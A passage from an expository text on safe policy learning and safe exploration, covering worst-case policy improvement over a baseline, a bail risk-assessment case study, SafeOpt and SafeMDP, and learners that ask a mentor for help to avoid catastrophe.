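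The hospital that gave dose 4 only to patients with severity scores of 0.5 or more had such a baseline. Under the Lipschitz condition used there, at least 80 per cent of patients who score 0.3 would recover on dose 4, and at least 70 per cent of those who score 0.1. Suppose the hospital gives both groups dose 2, on which 74 per cent of patients who score 0.3 and 78 per cent of those who score 0.1 recover.

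Let π̃(x) be the baseline's action for a patient with characteristics x. An *outcome model* m(a, x) gives the expected outcome of every action a for every kind of patient. The method considers the set M of all models that

- match the recorded averages wherever a is the baseline's action, and
- satisfy a stated assumption, such as a Lipschitz condition.

Let V(π, m) be the value of policy π if model m is true, after subtracting any cost of the actions themselves. For patients whom π treats as the baseline did, the records determine the value. For the others, it depends on m. The method chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

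maximise over π the minimum over m in M of V(π, m) − V(π̃).

In the example, the new policy switches patients who score 0.3 to dose 4 because this gains at least 0.06 per patient. It keeps patients who score 0.1 on dose 2 because switching them might lose 0.08.

The proof that the result is no worse than the baseline takes one line in the supplemental appendix. Write W(π) for the lowest value of π over all models in M, V(π) for its true value and π* for the chosen policy. Then

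V(π̃) = W(π̃) ≤ W(π*) ≤ V(π*).

The equality holds because the records determine the baseline's value, so it is the same under every model in M. The first inequality holds because π* has the highest worst-case value of all the candidates, which include the baseline. The last inequality holds if the true model is in M, because a policy's true value then can't be below its worst case.

The guarantee depends heavily on the Lipschitz condition, so the new policy may be worse than the old one if dose 4 is toxic for mild patients in a way the condition excludes. The guarantee also concerns an average, so some patients may lose while others gain more. It uses the policy maker's utility function, so the new policy may be worse for people who value the outcomes differently.

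With limited data, the recorded averages are uncertain, so Ben-Michael and colleagues put a confidence band around them and consider every model that fits within it. A wider set has lower worst cases, so the method falls back on the baseline more often. They prove that the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most an error term, with probability close to the chosen confidence level. For simple kinds of policy, that term shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of cases.

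The shortfall against the best possible policy may not shrink. The limit on this shortfall depends on how much the models in M disagree about the cases that the best policy would treat differently from the baseline. At the first hospital, where the baseline gives everyone dose 2, every term in the proof equals 0.68, and the guarantee holds only because nothing changes from the baseline.

### The pre-trial risk study

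Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that helps American judges decide whether to release people before trial. The system flags an arrestee as at risk of committing a new violent crime if they have four or more points for factors such as earlier violent convictions. The highest score in the data was six.

The data came from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 cases. The judge saw the assessment in 948 of them, chosen at random. The assessment's contents were not randomised, so an arrestee with three points never had a flag and one with five always did. The researchers compared cases with and without the assessment to estimate its effect on violent crime at each point total. They used a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the effect can change between neighbouring point totals, to bound the effect where the flag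 would have been different. To set that limit, they multiplied the largest such change in the data by a safety factor between 1 and 10.

Choosing an action also required deciding how bad a violent crime is relative to raising a flag. The researchers assigned a loss of 1 to raising a flag and tried losses between 1 and 20 for a violent crime. They left the right ratio to policy makers and the communities affected.

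When a violent crime counted as at most seven times as bad as a flag, the method raised the threshold from four points to at least six, even with a safety factor of 10. A threshold of six would reduce the number of flagged arrestees by 95 per cent. The data supported such a large change because showing judges the assessment had no meaningful effect on violent crime, except among arrestees with six points. For arrestees with more than four points, seeing the assessment made judges over 30 percentage points more likely to demand cash bail, but violent crime showed no corresponding fall among those with five points.

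With a safety factor of 3, the method returned to the existing threshold of four when the cost of a violent crime was at least 13 times that of a flag. Removing a flag saves 1 but adds an expected cost of u times any rise in the probability of a violent crime, where u is the cost of the crime. Removal is therefore worthwhile only if the average rise is less than 1/u. At a cost of 7, the rise can be as large as 14 percentage points, but at 13 it must stay below 8, and the bounds could not exclude a rise of that size. The method kept the flag because its effect was uncertain, not because the data showed that it prevented crime.

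A second analysis kept the threshold and changed the points for each risk factor, assuming that the factors' effects add up. At moderate costs, the new rule put less weight on earlier violent convictions and on whether the current charge was violent. At a cost of 14 or more, it was identical to the old rule. The researchers found some evidence that the effects do not just add up. When they allowed for interactions between pairs of factors, the method left the old rule unchanged.

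To judge which costs are realistic, Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents rated being assaulted as bad as spending between five days and six months in detention. An assault is then between one sixth and six times as bad as a month in detention, and the method would change the rule in that range. They accept that a higher ratio may be appropriate, because a flag is not the same as a month in detention. When they put the cost on the judges' decisions instead of the flag, the uncertainty was too great to support any reliable improvement.

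The study shows that bounds can justify relaxing a precaution before anyone has tried relaxing it. However, its 80 per cent confidence level would be a low standard of proof for a catastrophe, and its calculation allows fewer flags to offset more violent crimes, depending on the weight chosen for each.

### Rules with cut-offs and limits on harm

Many institutions make decisions by applying a cut-off to a score, and the cut-off often varies from place to place. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2026) uses this variation to narrow the bounds. Suppose one hospital gives dose 4 to patients with severity scores of 50 or more, and another gives it only to those with 70 or more. Both hospitals give dose 4 to patients scoring 70 or more, so those patients' records show how the hospitals' recovery rates differ on the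 same dose.

Suppose the first hospital's recovery rate on dose 4 is 3 percentage points higher than the second's at a score of 70, and the difference changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point of score. At a score of 60, the difference is between 1 and 5 percentage points. If 86 per cent of patients with that score recover on dose 4 at the first hospital, between 81 and 85 per cent would recover on it at the second. If only 78 per cent recover on dose 2 at the second hospital, it can safely give them dose 4. The method never moves a cut-off below 50, because neither hospital has given dose 4 to patients with scores below that.

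Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a Colombian loan programme for low-income students, in which each region had its own cut-off on a test. The new cut-offs raised the estimated worst-case rate of enrolment in further education. The gains were small, but they persisted when the total number of eligible students stayed the same.

A decision maker can also limit harm directly instead of relying on an average. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (Ek and Zachariah, 2025) defines *treatment risk* as the share of treated patients who do not benefit and so suffer the side effects for nothing. Its method looks for the policy with the fewest bad outcomes overall among those that keep the treatment risk below a limit τ with a stated confidence.

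In their illustration, 80 per cent of untreated patients have a bad outcome, whatever their age. With treatment, the figure rises from zero at age 30 to 50 per cent at age 80. Treating everyone minimises bad outcomes, but if ages are spread evenly, a quarter of those treated do not benefit. If that share is limited to 20 per cent, a policy with an age cut-off would stop treating people at 70. Those over 70 would then have a bad outcome in 80 per cent of cases instead of 40 to 50. The limit is worth these extra bad outcomes only if the treatment's side effects are serious.

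When unmeasured confounding makes the risk uncertain, the method uses the upper bound on the risk. Of the 500 severe patients who got dose 4 at the second hospital, 75 did not recover. If unrecorded factors can at most double or halve the odds of treatment, each of those 75 may represent up to 1 + 2 × (1/0.10 − 1) = 19 patients. The risk of giving dose 4 to all 5,000 severe patients is then at most 75 × 19/5,000, or 28.5 per cent. Allowing for chance variation raises this to a 90 per cent upper confidence bound of about 33 per cent, so the policy would fail a 30 per cent limit on risk. The calculation needs overlap, because if no severe patients had received dose 4, it would put the risk at zero.

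*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) considers a stricter idea of harm, in which killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. Even a perfect experiment can't determine how often a treatment kills someone who would have lived, because nobody sees the same patient's outcome under both treatments.

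Suppose doctors knew that World B was true. Dose 2 might have cured anywhere from none to all of the 10 per cent of patients who don't recover on dose 4. If h is the share of all patients whom dose 2 would cure but dose 4 would not, then the share whom dose 4 would cure but dose 2 would not is 0.22 + h. When each harm counts k times as much as a rescue, the net gain from dose 4 is 0.22 − (k − 1) × h. With h at its maximum of 0.10, the net gain is negative once k exceeds 3.2. A doctor who chooses by the worst case and gives harm more weight than that would keep to dose 2, even knowing both recovery rates exactly.

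In a study of heart catheters, an invasive diagnostic tool, the resulting rules varied substantially with this weight. They also depended on whether the researchers measured losses relative to always using the catheter, never using it, or using it ideally.

### Does caution make a wrong belief permanent?

In World B, the worst-case rule loses 220 recoveries per thousand patients and produces no evidence of this loss. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deferring to existing practice can keep a society from learning the merits of innovations. He explores dividing people between treatments as a way to learn, but with a dangerous action this would expose some of them to the harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method strongly favours the existing rule, and stress that a lack of strong evidence for change does not make that rule desirable.

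The objection is correct about the rule, but a hospital following the rule can still use the bounds to identify evidence that would change the choice. The worst-case rule will select dose 4 once the lower bound for dose 4 exceeds 0.68. A Lipschitz condition alone can't raise the bound that far, so researchers need evidence of a benefit.

In the earlier enzyme example, dose 4 cured 90 per cent of patients who had the enzyme and 10 per cent of those who lacked it. If doctors could establish those two rates without giving the dose, they could justify giving dose 4 to everyone if blood tests found the enzyme in more than 72.5 per cent of patients. Proof that dose 4 poisons at least a third of patients would bring its upper bound below 0.68, and the hospital could stop investigating it.

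Regret also measures the value of better evidence. With bounds of 0.38 and 0.98, keeping to dose 2 loses at most 300 recoveries per thousand patients, so better information about dose 4 could gain at most that many. If the maximum were 3 per thousand, an expensive study might not be worthwhile.

The Dane County study shows how to tell which gaps more data would fill. In one analysis, the system had recommended cash bail in only three cases with a score of 3 on the scale for new crimes, so more such cases would help. More data from the existing formulas would not help with the scores for missing a court date and for new crimes of any kind, which each have six levels. To identify even the simple additive model, researchers would need to see all six levels alongside every value of each risk factor. The formulas do not produce those combinations, so someone would have to change how the scores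 are assigned.

The worst-case rule does not prompt anyone to look for such evidence. Each time a hospital following the rule decides to keep to dose 2, it should therefore record what finding would reverse that decision and who is responsible for looking for it.

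## Testing nearby actions in small steps

The learner can look for evidence about dose 4 by trying a dose just above dose 2. If recovery changes by at most 0.15 per unit of dose, a slightly larger dose can't be much worse than dose 2, and the result there will narrow the bounds on higher doses. Researchers call this approach *safe exploration*. The learner starts with actions it knows are safe, then tries only actions whose lower bound clears a safety threshold, and uses each result to work out what else it may try.

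### From dose 2 towards dose 4

Suppose the hospital refuses to give any dose whose recovery rate might be below 0.55, and can prepare doses in steps of half a unit. Suppose also, for now, that each measured rate is exact. Recovery at dose 3 could be as low as 0.68 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.53, so the system can't try that dose. Recovery at dose 2.5 is at least 0.68 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.605, so the system can try that one. The table shows how testing could proceed from there, in a world that is neither World A nor World B.

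| Dose | Lower bound before the trial | Result | Bounds on dose 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Already in the records | 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 0.605 | 0.68 | 0.455 to 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.81 |
| 3.5 | 0.585 | 0.60 | 0.525 to 0.675 |

Dose 4 still doesn't qualify for a trial, because its recovery rate might be as low as 0.525. But a trial is no longer necessary, because the rate is at most 0.675, which is below the 0.68 at dose 2. The system can therefore rule out dose 4 without anyone taking it. The system's old belief that the rate was 0.10 was too low by at least 0.425, but it happened to lead to the right dose.

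In World B, the same procedure leads to dose 4. If recovery rises steadily from 0.68 at dose 2 to 0.90 at dose 4, it is 0.79 at dose 3. That result puts the lower bound for dose 4 at 0.64, which is high enough for it to qualify. A result of 0.845 at dose 3.5 raises the bound to 0.77. This is above the 0.68 at dose 2, so even the worst-case rule would now choose dose 4, before any patient has received it.

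The longest step the system may take is its margin above the threshold, divided by L. From dose 2 this is 0.13/0.15, or about 0.87 units, so a hospital that could prepare only whole doses could not test any other dose. The threshold also applies only to the average. At dose 3.5, eight fewer patients per hundred recover than at dose 2, and someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

Measured recovery rates are estimates, so the system has to use the lower end of a confidence interval instead. With intervals of two standard errors, certifying dose 3 takes about 290 patients on dose 2.5, and certifying dose 3.5 takes about 730 on dose 3. Showing that dose 4 is worse than dose 2 would take about 38,400 patients on dose 3.5, because 0.675 and 0.68 are so close, and would lose about 3,000 recoveries. A sensible hospital would stop much sooner. After 600 patients on dose 3.5, the upper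 bound on dose 4's recovery rate is 0.715, so switching to it could gain at most 3.5 percentage points.

### The SafeOpt algorithm

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this procedure into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The user supplies a list of possible actions, at least one action that is safe to start with, the threshold h, the limit L and a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. Given some noisy results, the Gaussian process provides an estimate for every action and a measure of its uncertainty. SafeOpt uses these to calculate a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each action x. In every round, it does the following:

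1. It adds an action x′ to the safe set if l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some action x already in the set, where d is the distance between the two.
2. It lists the *potential maximisers*, which are the safe actions that could still turn out to be the best in the set.
3. It lists the *expanders*, which are the safe actions that would add something to the set if their results were as good as their upper bounds.
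4. It tries the action on these two lists with the widest gap between its bounds, and updates the Gaussian process with the result.

Expanders matter because a worse action can still be informative. In the table, dose 3 does worse than dose 2.5, but the system needs the result at dose 3 to certify dose 3.5. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a variant that always takes the safe action with the highest upper bound. On 100 randomly generated functions, the variant did worse on average because it sometimes neglected poor actions at the edge of the safe set and got stuck.

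The guarantee concerns the actions that a learner can reach through safe ones. Let f(x) be the true average result of x, and suppose the learner can measure it only to within ε. From a safe set S, the learner can certify any x′ for which

f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S.

Adding these actions to S and repeating the step until nothing new qualifies gives the *safely reachable set*. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an action below the threshold, and that after a finite number of rounds it identifies an action within ε of the best one in this set. They don't guarantee finding the best action overall, because a learner with this accuracy can't certify any action outside the set as safe. For the doses in the table, an ε of 0.05 would end the set at dose 3, since 0.66 − 0.05 − 0.075 is only 0.535.

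Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on recorded data. One data set contained ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the overall average. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, the fourth recommendation from a standard algorithm with no safety rule, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe. The other data set contained the muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries to 351 electrical stimulations. The standard algorithm soon chose settings below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

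The proof needs extremely wide confidence intervals. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and in round t,

β = 2B + 300γ · log³(t/δ),

where B limits how complex the curve can be and γ measures how much t results can reveal about it. Even if γ were only 1, round 100 of a run with δ = 0.05 would need about 360 standard deviations on each side. Intervals this wide would keep a hospital at dose 2 for a very long time, so anyone who uses narrower ones has to rely on experience instead of the theorem.

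### Missed warnings, cliffs and gaps

Dose 2 gives the system a safe start, but the guarantee also requires warning signs that the system can observe in time. If dose 3 cures patients within a month and destroys their livers within a year, the system will keep raising the dose based on monthly recovery rates. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety measures, and an action qualifies only if it passes all of them. A hospital could use this to add a blood test for early liver damage, provided someone suspects that the drug harms the liver.

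The guarantee fails if L is too low. In World A, the toxic-threshold formula from earlier gives a recovery of 0.54 at dose 2.5. With L = 0.15, the system calculates that recovery will be at least 0.605, so it tries the dose, and recovery falls just below the system's threshold. This failure is mild, and it shows that L is too low, because recovery has fallen almost twice as fast as L allows. The system can stop there and raise L.

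There is no such warning if recovery drops suddenly. Suppose recovery stays at 0.68 up to dose 3 but is only 0.10 at dose 3.5. Every result up to dose 3 fits the limit, so the system calculates a lower bound of 0.605 for recovery at dose 3.5 and tries it. Nine in ten of the patients who get that dose fail to recover. The hospital can limit the harm by treating one patient at a time and waiting for each result, but this doesn't protect the first patient.

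Raising L makes the steps safer but also less informative. The formula for World A never falls by more than 0.31 per unit up to dose 4. With L set to 0.31 and very small steps, the system stays above its threshold and stops just short of dose 2.5. Its bounds on dose 4 are then 0.08 to 1, so it has learned almost nothing about that dose.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most existing methods for adding a critical setting like L. Some versions of SafeOpt, including the one in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), drop L and rely on the Gaussian process alone. But the user still has to specify how smooth the curve is likely to be, so these versions can also fail at a sudden drop.

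Even with a correct limit, the system may never reach the best action. Suppose recovery falls from 0.68 at dose 2 to 0.50 at dose 3, then climbs to 0.90 at dose 4. With L = 0.40, which is correct here, the system gets no further than about dose 2.7, where recovery has dropped to 0.55. Dose 4 is safe and far better than dose 2, but recovery falls below the threshold at doses near 3, and the steps are too short to skip them. *BOATS* (2024) describes this problem for SafeOpt when the safe actions form separate regions and the starting set doesn't include all of them. *GoSafe* (2021), which presents a method for robots, likewise guarantees finding the best action overall only if that action is in the safely reachable set. A hospital might still get past dose 3 if, for example, a second drug prevented the harm there. The system could then raise the dose while patients took both drugs, and slowly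 withdraw the second.

### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, but some actions change what the learner can do next. A rover may reach the bottom of a crater undamaged but be unable to get out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines safety as the ability to return. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. Many exploration methods assume that such a process is *ergodic*, meaning that the learner can eventually get from any situation to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Their method uses only policies that keep a way back with high probability. According to the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), the method considers only some of these policies, so it may explore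 less than it safely could.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the return condition with SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each move leads but not which places are safe. It enters a new place only if

- the lower bound on that place's safety clears the threshold,
- it can get there from a place it has already accepted, and
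- it can get back from there through places that also clear the threshold.

The same conditions would matter for a drug that patients can't stop suddenly. Before giving a patient dose 3, the system would have to certify dose 3 and each smaller dose on the way back down.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of Mars covering 120 by 70 metres. They had in mind a rover that can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, so they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and avoided a crater it could not have left. Without the return condition, the simulated rover soon got stuck. With the return condition but no safety threshold, it attempted a slope that was too steep. Without expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

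This success doesn't test the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues used intervals of only 1.4 standard deviations. They aimed for safety in each round, not over the whole run. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter warn in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) that a learner with only per-round safety will eventually do something dangerous if it runs long enough.

The Analogous Safe-state Exploration algorithm aims to stay safe throughout the run, even when the same action can have different results. Its developers compare it to a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The user tells the algorithm which situations and actions resemble each other, and how much the probabilities of their results can differ. The algorithm practises on the safe ones and applies what it learns to the others. It takes a new action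 only after establishing a safe way back from every possible result.

The algorithm can list those results only if it is given a number τ such that every possible result has a probability of at least τ. Suppose τ is 5 per cent for reactions to a drug. If a reaction never occurs among 90 patients, the algorithm can rule it out with 99 per cent confidence. Suppose also that the probabilities at a second dose differ from those at the first by at most τ/4 in total. The reaction then has a probability of at most 1.25 per cent at the second dose, and since no possible reaction is that rare, the algorithm can rule it out there too. This reasoning fails if a fatal reaction occurs in one patient in a thousand. Setting τ to 0.001 would cover that case, but ruling the reaction out would then take about 4,600 patients.

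Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never takes a dangerous action and does almost as well as the best safe policy in all but a limited number of steps. The algorithm is given the actions that do immediate harm, but has to learn which ones lead to harm later. In two simulated worlds, it and the other safe methods never reached a dangerous situation. Three methods with no safety rule reached an average of 83 to 5,016 dangerous situations, depending on the method and the world.

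### Where the first safe actions come from

All these methods start with some knowledge of what is safe, and recent work on more complex tasks tries to learn that knowledge. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure. The network first needs examples of unsafe actions, which the learner can collect harmlessly in a simulator but not by treating patients.

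In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) train a safety policy in simulation solely to avoid failure. A second policy then learns to reach targets, and the safety policy takes over whenever the risk gets too high. The method assumes that staying upright works the same way everywhere, much as a hiker who knows how to avoid falling can explore unfamiliar country. They tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated drone, where doing nothing also leads to failure.

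Over 500,000 steps, the cart made between 0 and 27 mistakes per run. It reached about 70 per cent of its targets, compared with 98 per cent for a standard method that ignored safety and made far more mistakes. The drone made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps and reached almost as many targets as the standard method. The results depended heavily on the safety policy. One of the cart's four safety policies led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. Every time the cart made a mistake, the safety policy had already taken over, but too late. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues made it take over earlier, the cart made no mistakes but reached few of its targets.

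A learner can also become more cautious with each failure until it stops moving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studied learners that work out a safe set from recorded demonstrations and then update it as they act. In one task, a simulated robot had to steer around a block to reach a goal. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, it often failed, and each failure made the safe set smaller. After 50 updates, the set was practically empty, and the robot stayed where it started because it expected every move to be unsafe.

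Their remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, deletes the latest 25 episodes from the learner's memory if the results were poor. This reduced the number of demonstrations needed from 125 to 25, and allowed the learner to learn a harder task that the original method couldn't learn with any number of demonstrations. The remedy is questionable for dangerous actions, because the deleted episodes may contain real evidence of harm. The method also learns where the limits are from demonstrations that break them on purpose, as half of the 200 demonstrations did in one experiment.

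Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, set a stricter standard, under which the learner should not visit unsafe situations even during training. Their method keeps the learner close to a *behaviour policy*. If this policy is a hand-written controller, it collects the data itself. If it is an imitation of safe records, the learner trains only on those records. The behaviour policy doesn't have to perform well, but it has to vary its actions and stay within the safe region. The learned policy then chooses each action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

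π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_b is a slightly smoothed version of the behaviour policy, Q is the estimated value and λ sets how strongly the learner sticks to that policy. Suppose the smoothed policy gives dose 4 to one patient in a thousand and dose 2 to the rest, and λ is 0.1. Even with correct values of 0.90 and 0.68, the learned policy would give dose 4 to fewer than 1 per cent of patients.

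In a simulated pole-balancing task with two actions, the method learned to balance the pole perfectly from imperfect but safe behaviour, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy imitated from records, it was too cautious and performed poorly. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice their approach still allows a small chance of unsafe visits.

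The other test was a frozen lake with 16 squares, where the learner earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a hole. Because the data contained no step into a hole, the estimated value of such a step stayed at its starting value of zero, which happens to be correct in this game. But if the designers had mistaken a safe shortcut for a hole, the shortcut's estimated value would also have stayed at zero.

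## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

On the frozen lake, someone who had crossed before could have told the learner that the shortcut was safe. A *mentor* is a person or trusted system that a learner can ask for this kind of help. The mentor either says what it would do in the learner's situation or takes over for a while. The learner then gets information that it would otherwise have to try the action to get.

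Advice can replace trials only if the mentor knows something the learner doesn't. The learner also has to recognise when it needs help, or it will ask about everything or ask too late. Finally, an answer about one patient has to be useful for others. Otherwise the learner would have to ask about every patient.

### A model in which only safety counts

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turned these requirements into a mathematical model. In each round the learner sees a situation x, such as a patient's severity score. It either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who names an action, and the learner takes it. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe is therefore the product

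μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T).

Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. In most learning theory, the goal is for the average regret per round to go to zero, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rare. Here, total regret has to go to zero as the number of rounds grows. An extra risk of 1 in 10,000 per patient reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 37 per cent over 10,000 patients.

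The learner never observes the payoffs, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. A doctor, for example, can see whether a dose poisoned a patient, but not how likely it was to do so.

To use an answer for other patients, the learner relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. If m(x) is the action the mentor would take in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

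where d is the distance between them. Suppose L is 0.5 and the mentor chose dose 2 for a patient with a severity score of 0.30. For a patient who scores 0.32, dose 2 is then at most 0.01 riskier than whatever the mentor would have chosen. If the mentor always picks the safest action, local generalization follows from a Lipschitz condition across patients. But it covers only actions that the mentor chooses for somebody, so it gives no information about dose 4 if the mentor never uses that dose.

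Abrupt changes are a problem here too. In their 2025 extension of this work, Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption might fail for a learner that measured distance in millimetres. They reply that a better description of the two cases would place them far apart. That is true, but someone has to know about the jump to write such a description.

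### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In that case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the learner knows L and the whole sequence of patients in advance.

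Their proof divides the range of severity scores into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other has a small risk, which is highest in the middle and zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without breaking the limit L. Asking about a patient in one section therefore gives no information about any other section.

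Suppose there are a million patients, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong for about 450,000 patients. Each wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe of at most 0.00005, and half that on average. The learner therefore has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of patients. If there were fewer sections than questions, the learner could ask about every section. With a million sections, the risk of a wrong action would be at most 0.0000005, and even a learner that was wrong every time would have about a 61 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

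Assuming that the mentor's policy is simpler than this avoids the problem. The *VC dimension* of a set of policies is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for each possible way of assigning two actions to them. Policies that give dose 2 below some severity score and dose 1 above it have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them gives dose 1 to the milder of two patients and dose 2 to the sicker one. The policies in the proof can switch independently in each section, so their VC dimension is the number of sections, which grows without limit.

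Suppose the learner knows a set of policies that contains the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. If the situations also don't concentrate too heavily in any small region, the learner's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor can both go to zero. If an opponent can choose every situation, the set needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of wrong predictions such an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The cut-off policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension when scores can take any value, because the opponent can keep picking patients whose scores fall in the range where the cut-off might still lie.

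The learner needs local generalization even when the set of policies is simple. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action might be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid every mistake.

### Deciding when to ask

The learner gives each candidate policy a weight. Plaut and colleagues describe a version in which, in every round, it does the following:

1. It draws a proposed action at random, favouring actions that policies with large weights recommend.
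2. It looks for an earlier case within a distance ε in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If there is none, it asks and takes the mentor's action.
3. With a fixed small probability it asks in any case, and then multiplies the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer by about 0.37.

Suppose ε is 0.10, and the mentor has chosen dose 2 for a patient who scored 0.30 and dose 1 for one who scored 0.70. The next patient scores 0.35. If the learner proposes dose 2, it goes ahead, because the mentor chose that dose for a patient only 0.05 away. If it proposes dose 1, it asks the mentor, because the nearest patient for whom the mentor chose that dose is 0.35 away. If it proposes dose 4, it asks whatever the patient's score, because the mentor has never chosen that dose.

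If the learner asks about k random patients out of T, it makes roughly T/k mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk, because the distance check ensures that the mentor chose the same action in a case at most ε away. With one feature per patient and a million patients, the theorem sets k to about 32,000 and ε to 0.001. The learner then makes about 32 mistakes, which together add at most about 0.03 × L to the risk.

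With n features, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question shrink only like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows the results for a million patients, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Features | Share of patients it asks about | Distance beyond which it asks | Scale of total regret | Increase in patients needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 16 times |
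| 5 | 32% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 4,096 times |
| 20 | 72% | 0.52 | 0.72 | 4.4 trillion times |

Plaut and colleagues' original algorithm has a slightly better bound on regret but asks more often. With five features, its regret is 0.28 and it asks the mentor about 53 per cent of patients.

These figures are optimistic because the regret bound also contains the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million patients. With five features, even if every other constant were 1, the bound would stay above 1 until there had been about 10²⁰ patients. Hospitals use far more than five features to describe a patient, so although the theorem shows that safe learning from a mentor is possible in principle, it doesn't show that a hospital could rely on this algorithm.

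### Earning reward as well as staying safe

A learner can often avoid catastrophe by doing very little, and the first model doesn't reward it for doing more. The model also assumes that the learner's actions don't affect which situations come next, though they usually do. The 2025 extension by Plaut and colleagues adds rewards and irreversible changes. The learner and the mentor start from the same situation and run separately for T steps, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, if the mentor reached Heaven and the learner ended up in Hell, the learner's regret would be T − 1.

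The proof converts an algorithm for an ordinary prediction problem into one for this harder problem, in three steps called *reductions*:

1. They start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and always learns the right answer afterwards. They let it ask at random k times in T rounds and learn only from those answers. Its number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most about T/k.
2. They add the distance check, so that the learner asks in unfamiliar situations. This turns a good predictor into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.
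3. They prove that any algorithm with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm.

The last step is surprising, because avoiding catastrophe in an environment does not generally lead to high reward in it. It works because the learner never sees the payoffs, so its behavior does not depend on them, and the safety bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore use the payoffs to represent the probabilities of moving into particular situations. A small total regret then means that the learner's actions rarely lead to situations that the mentor's actions would not have led to. Departing from the mentor's path can reduce reward by up to one unit in each remaining step, so the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the safety regret.

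If the safety regret is 0.03 over a million steps, the learner may lose about 30,000 units of reward, or 3 per cent of the maximum. With five features, it may lose 32 per cent. In both cases, the learner's average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question go to zero as T grows. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for an environment with infinitely many situations, irreversible actions and no resets.

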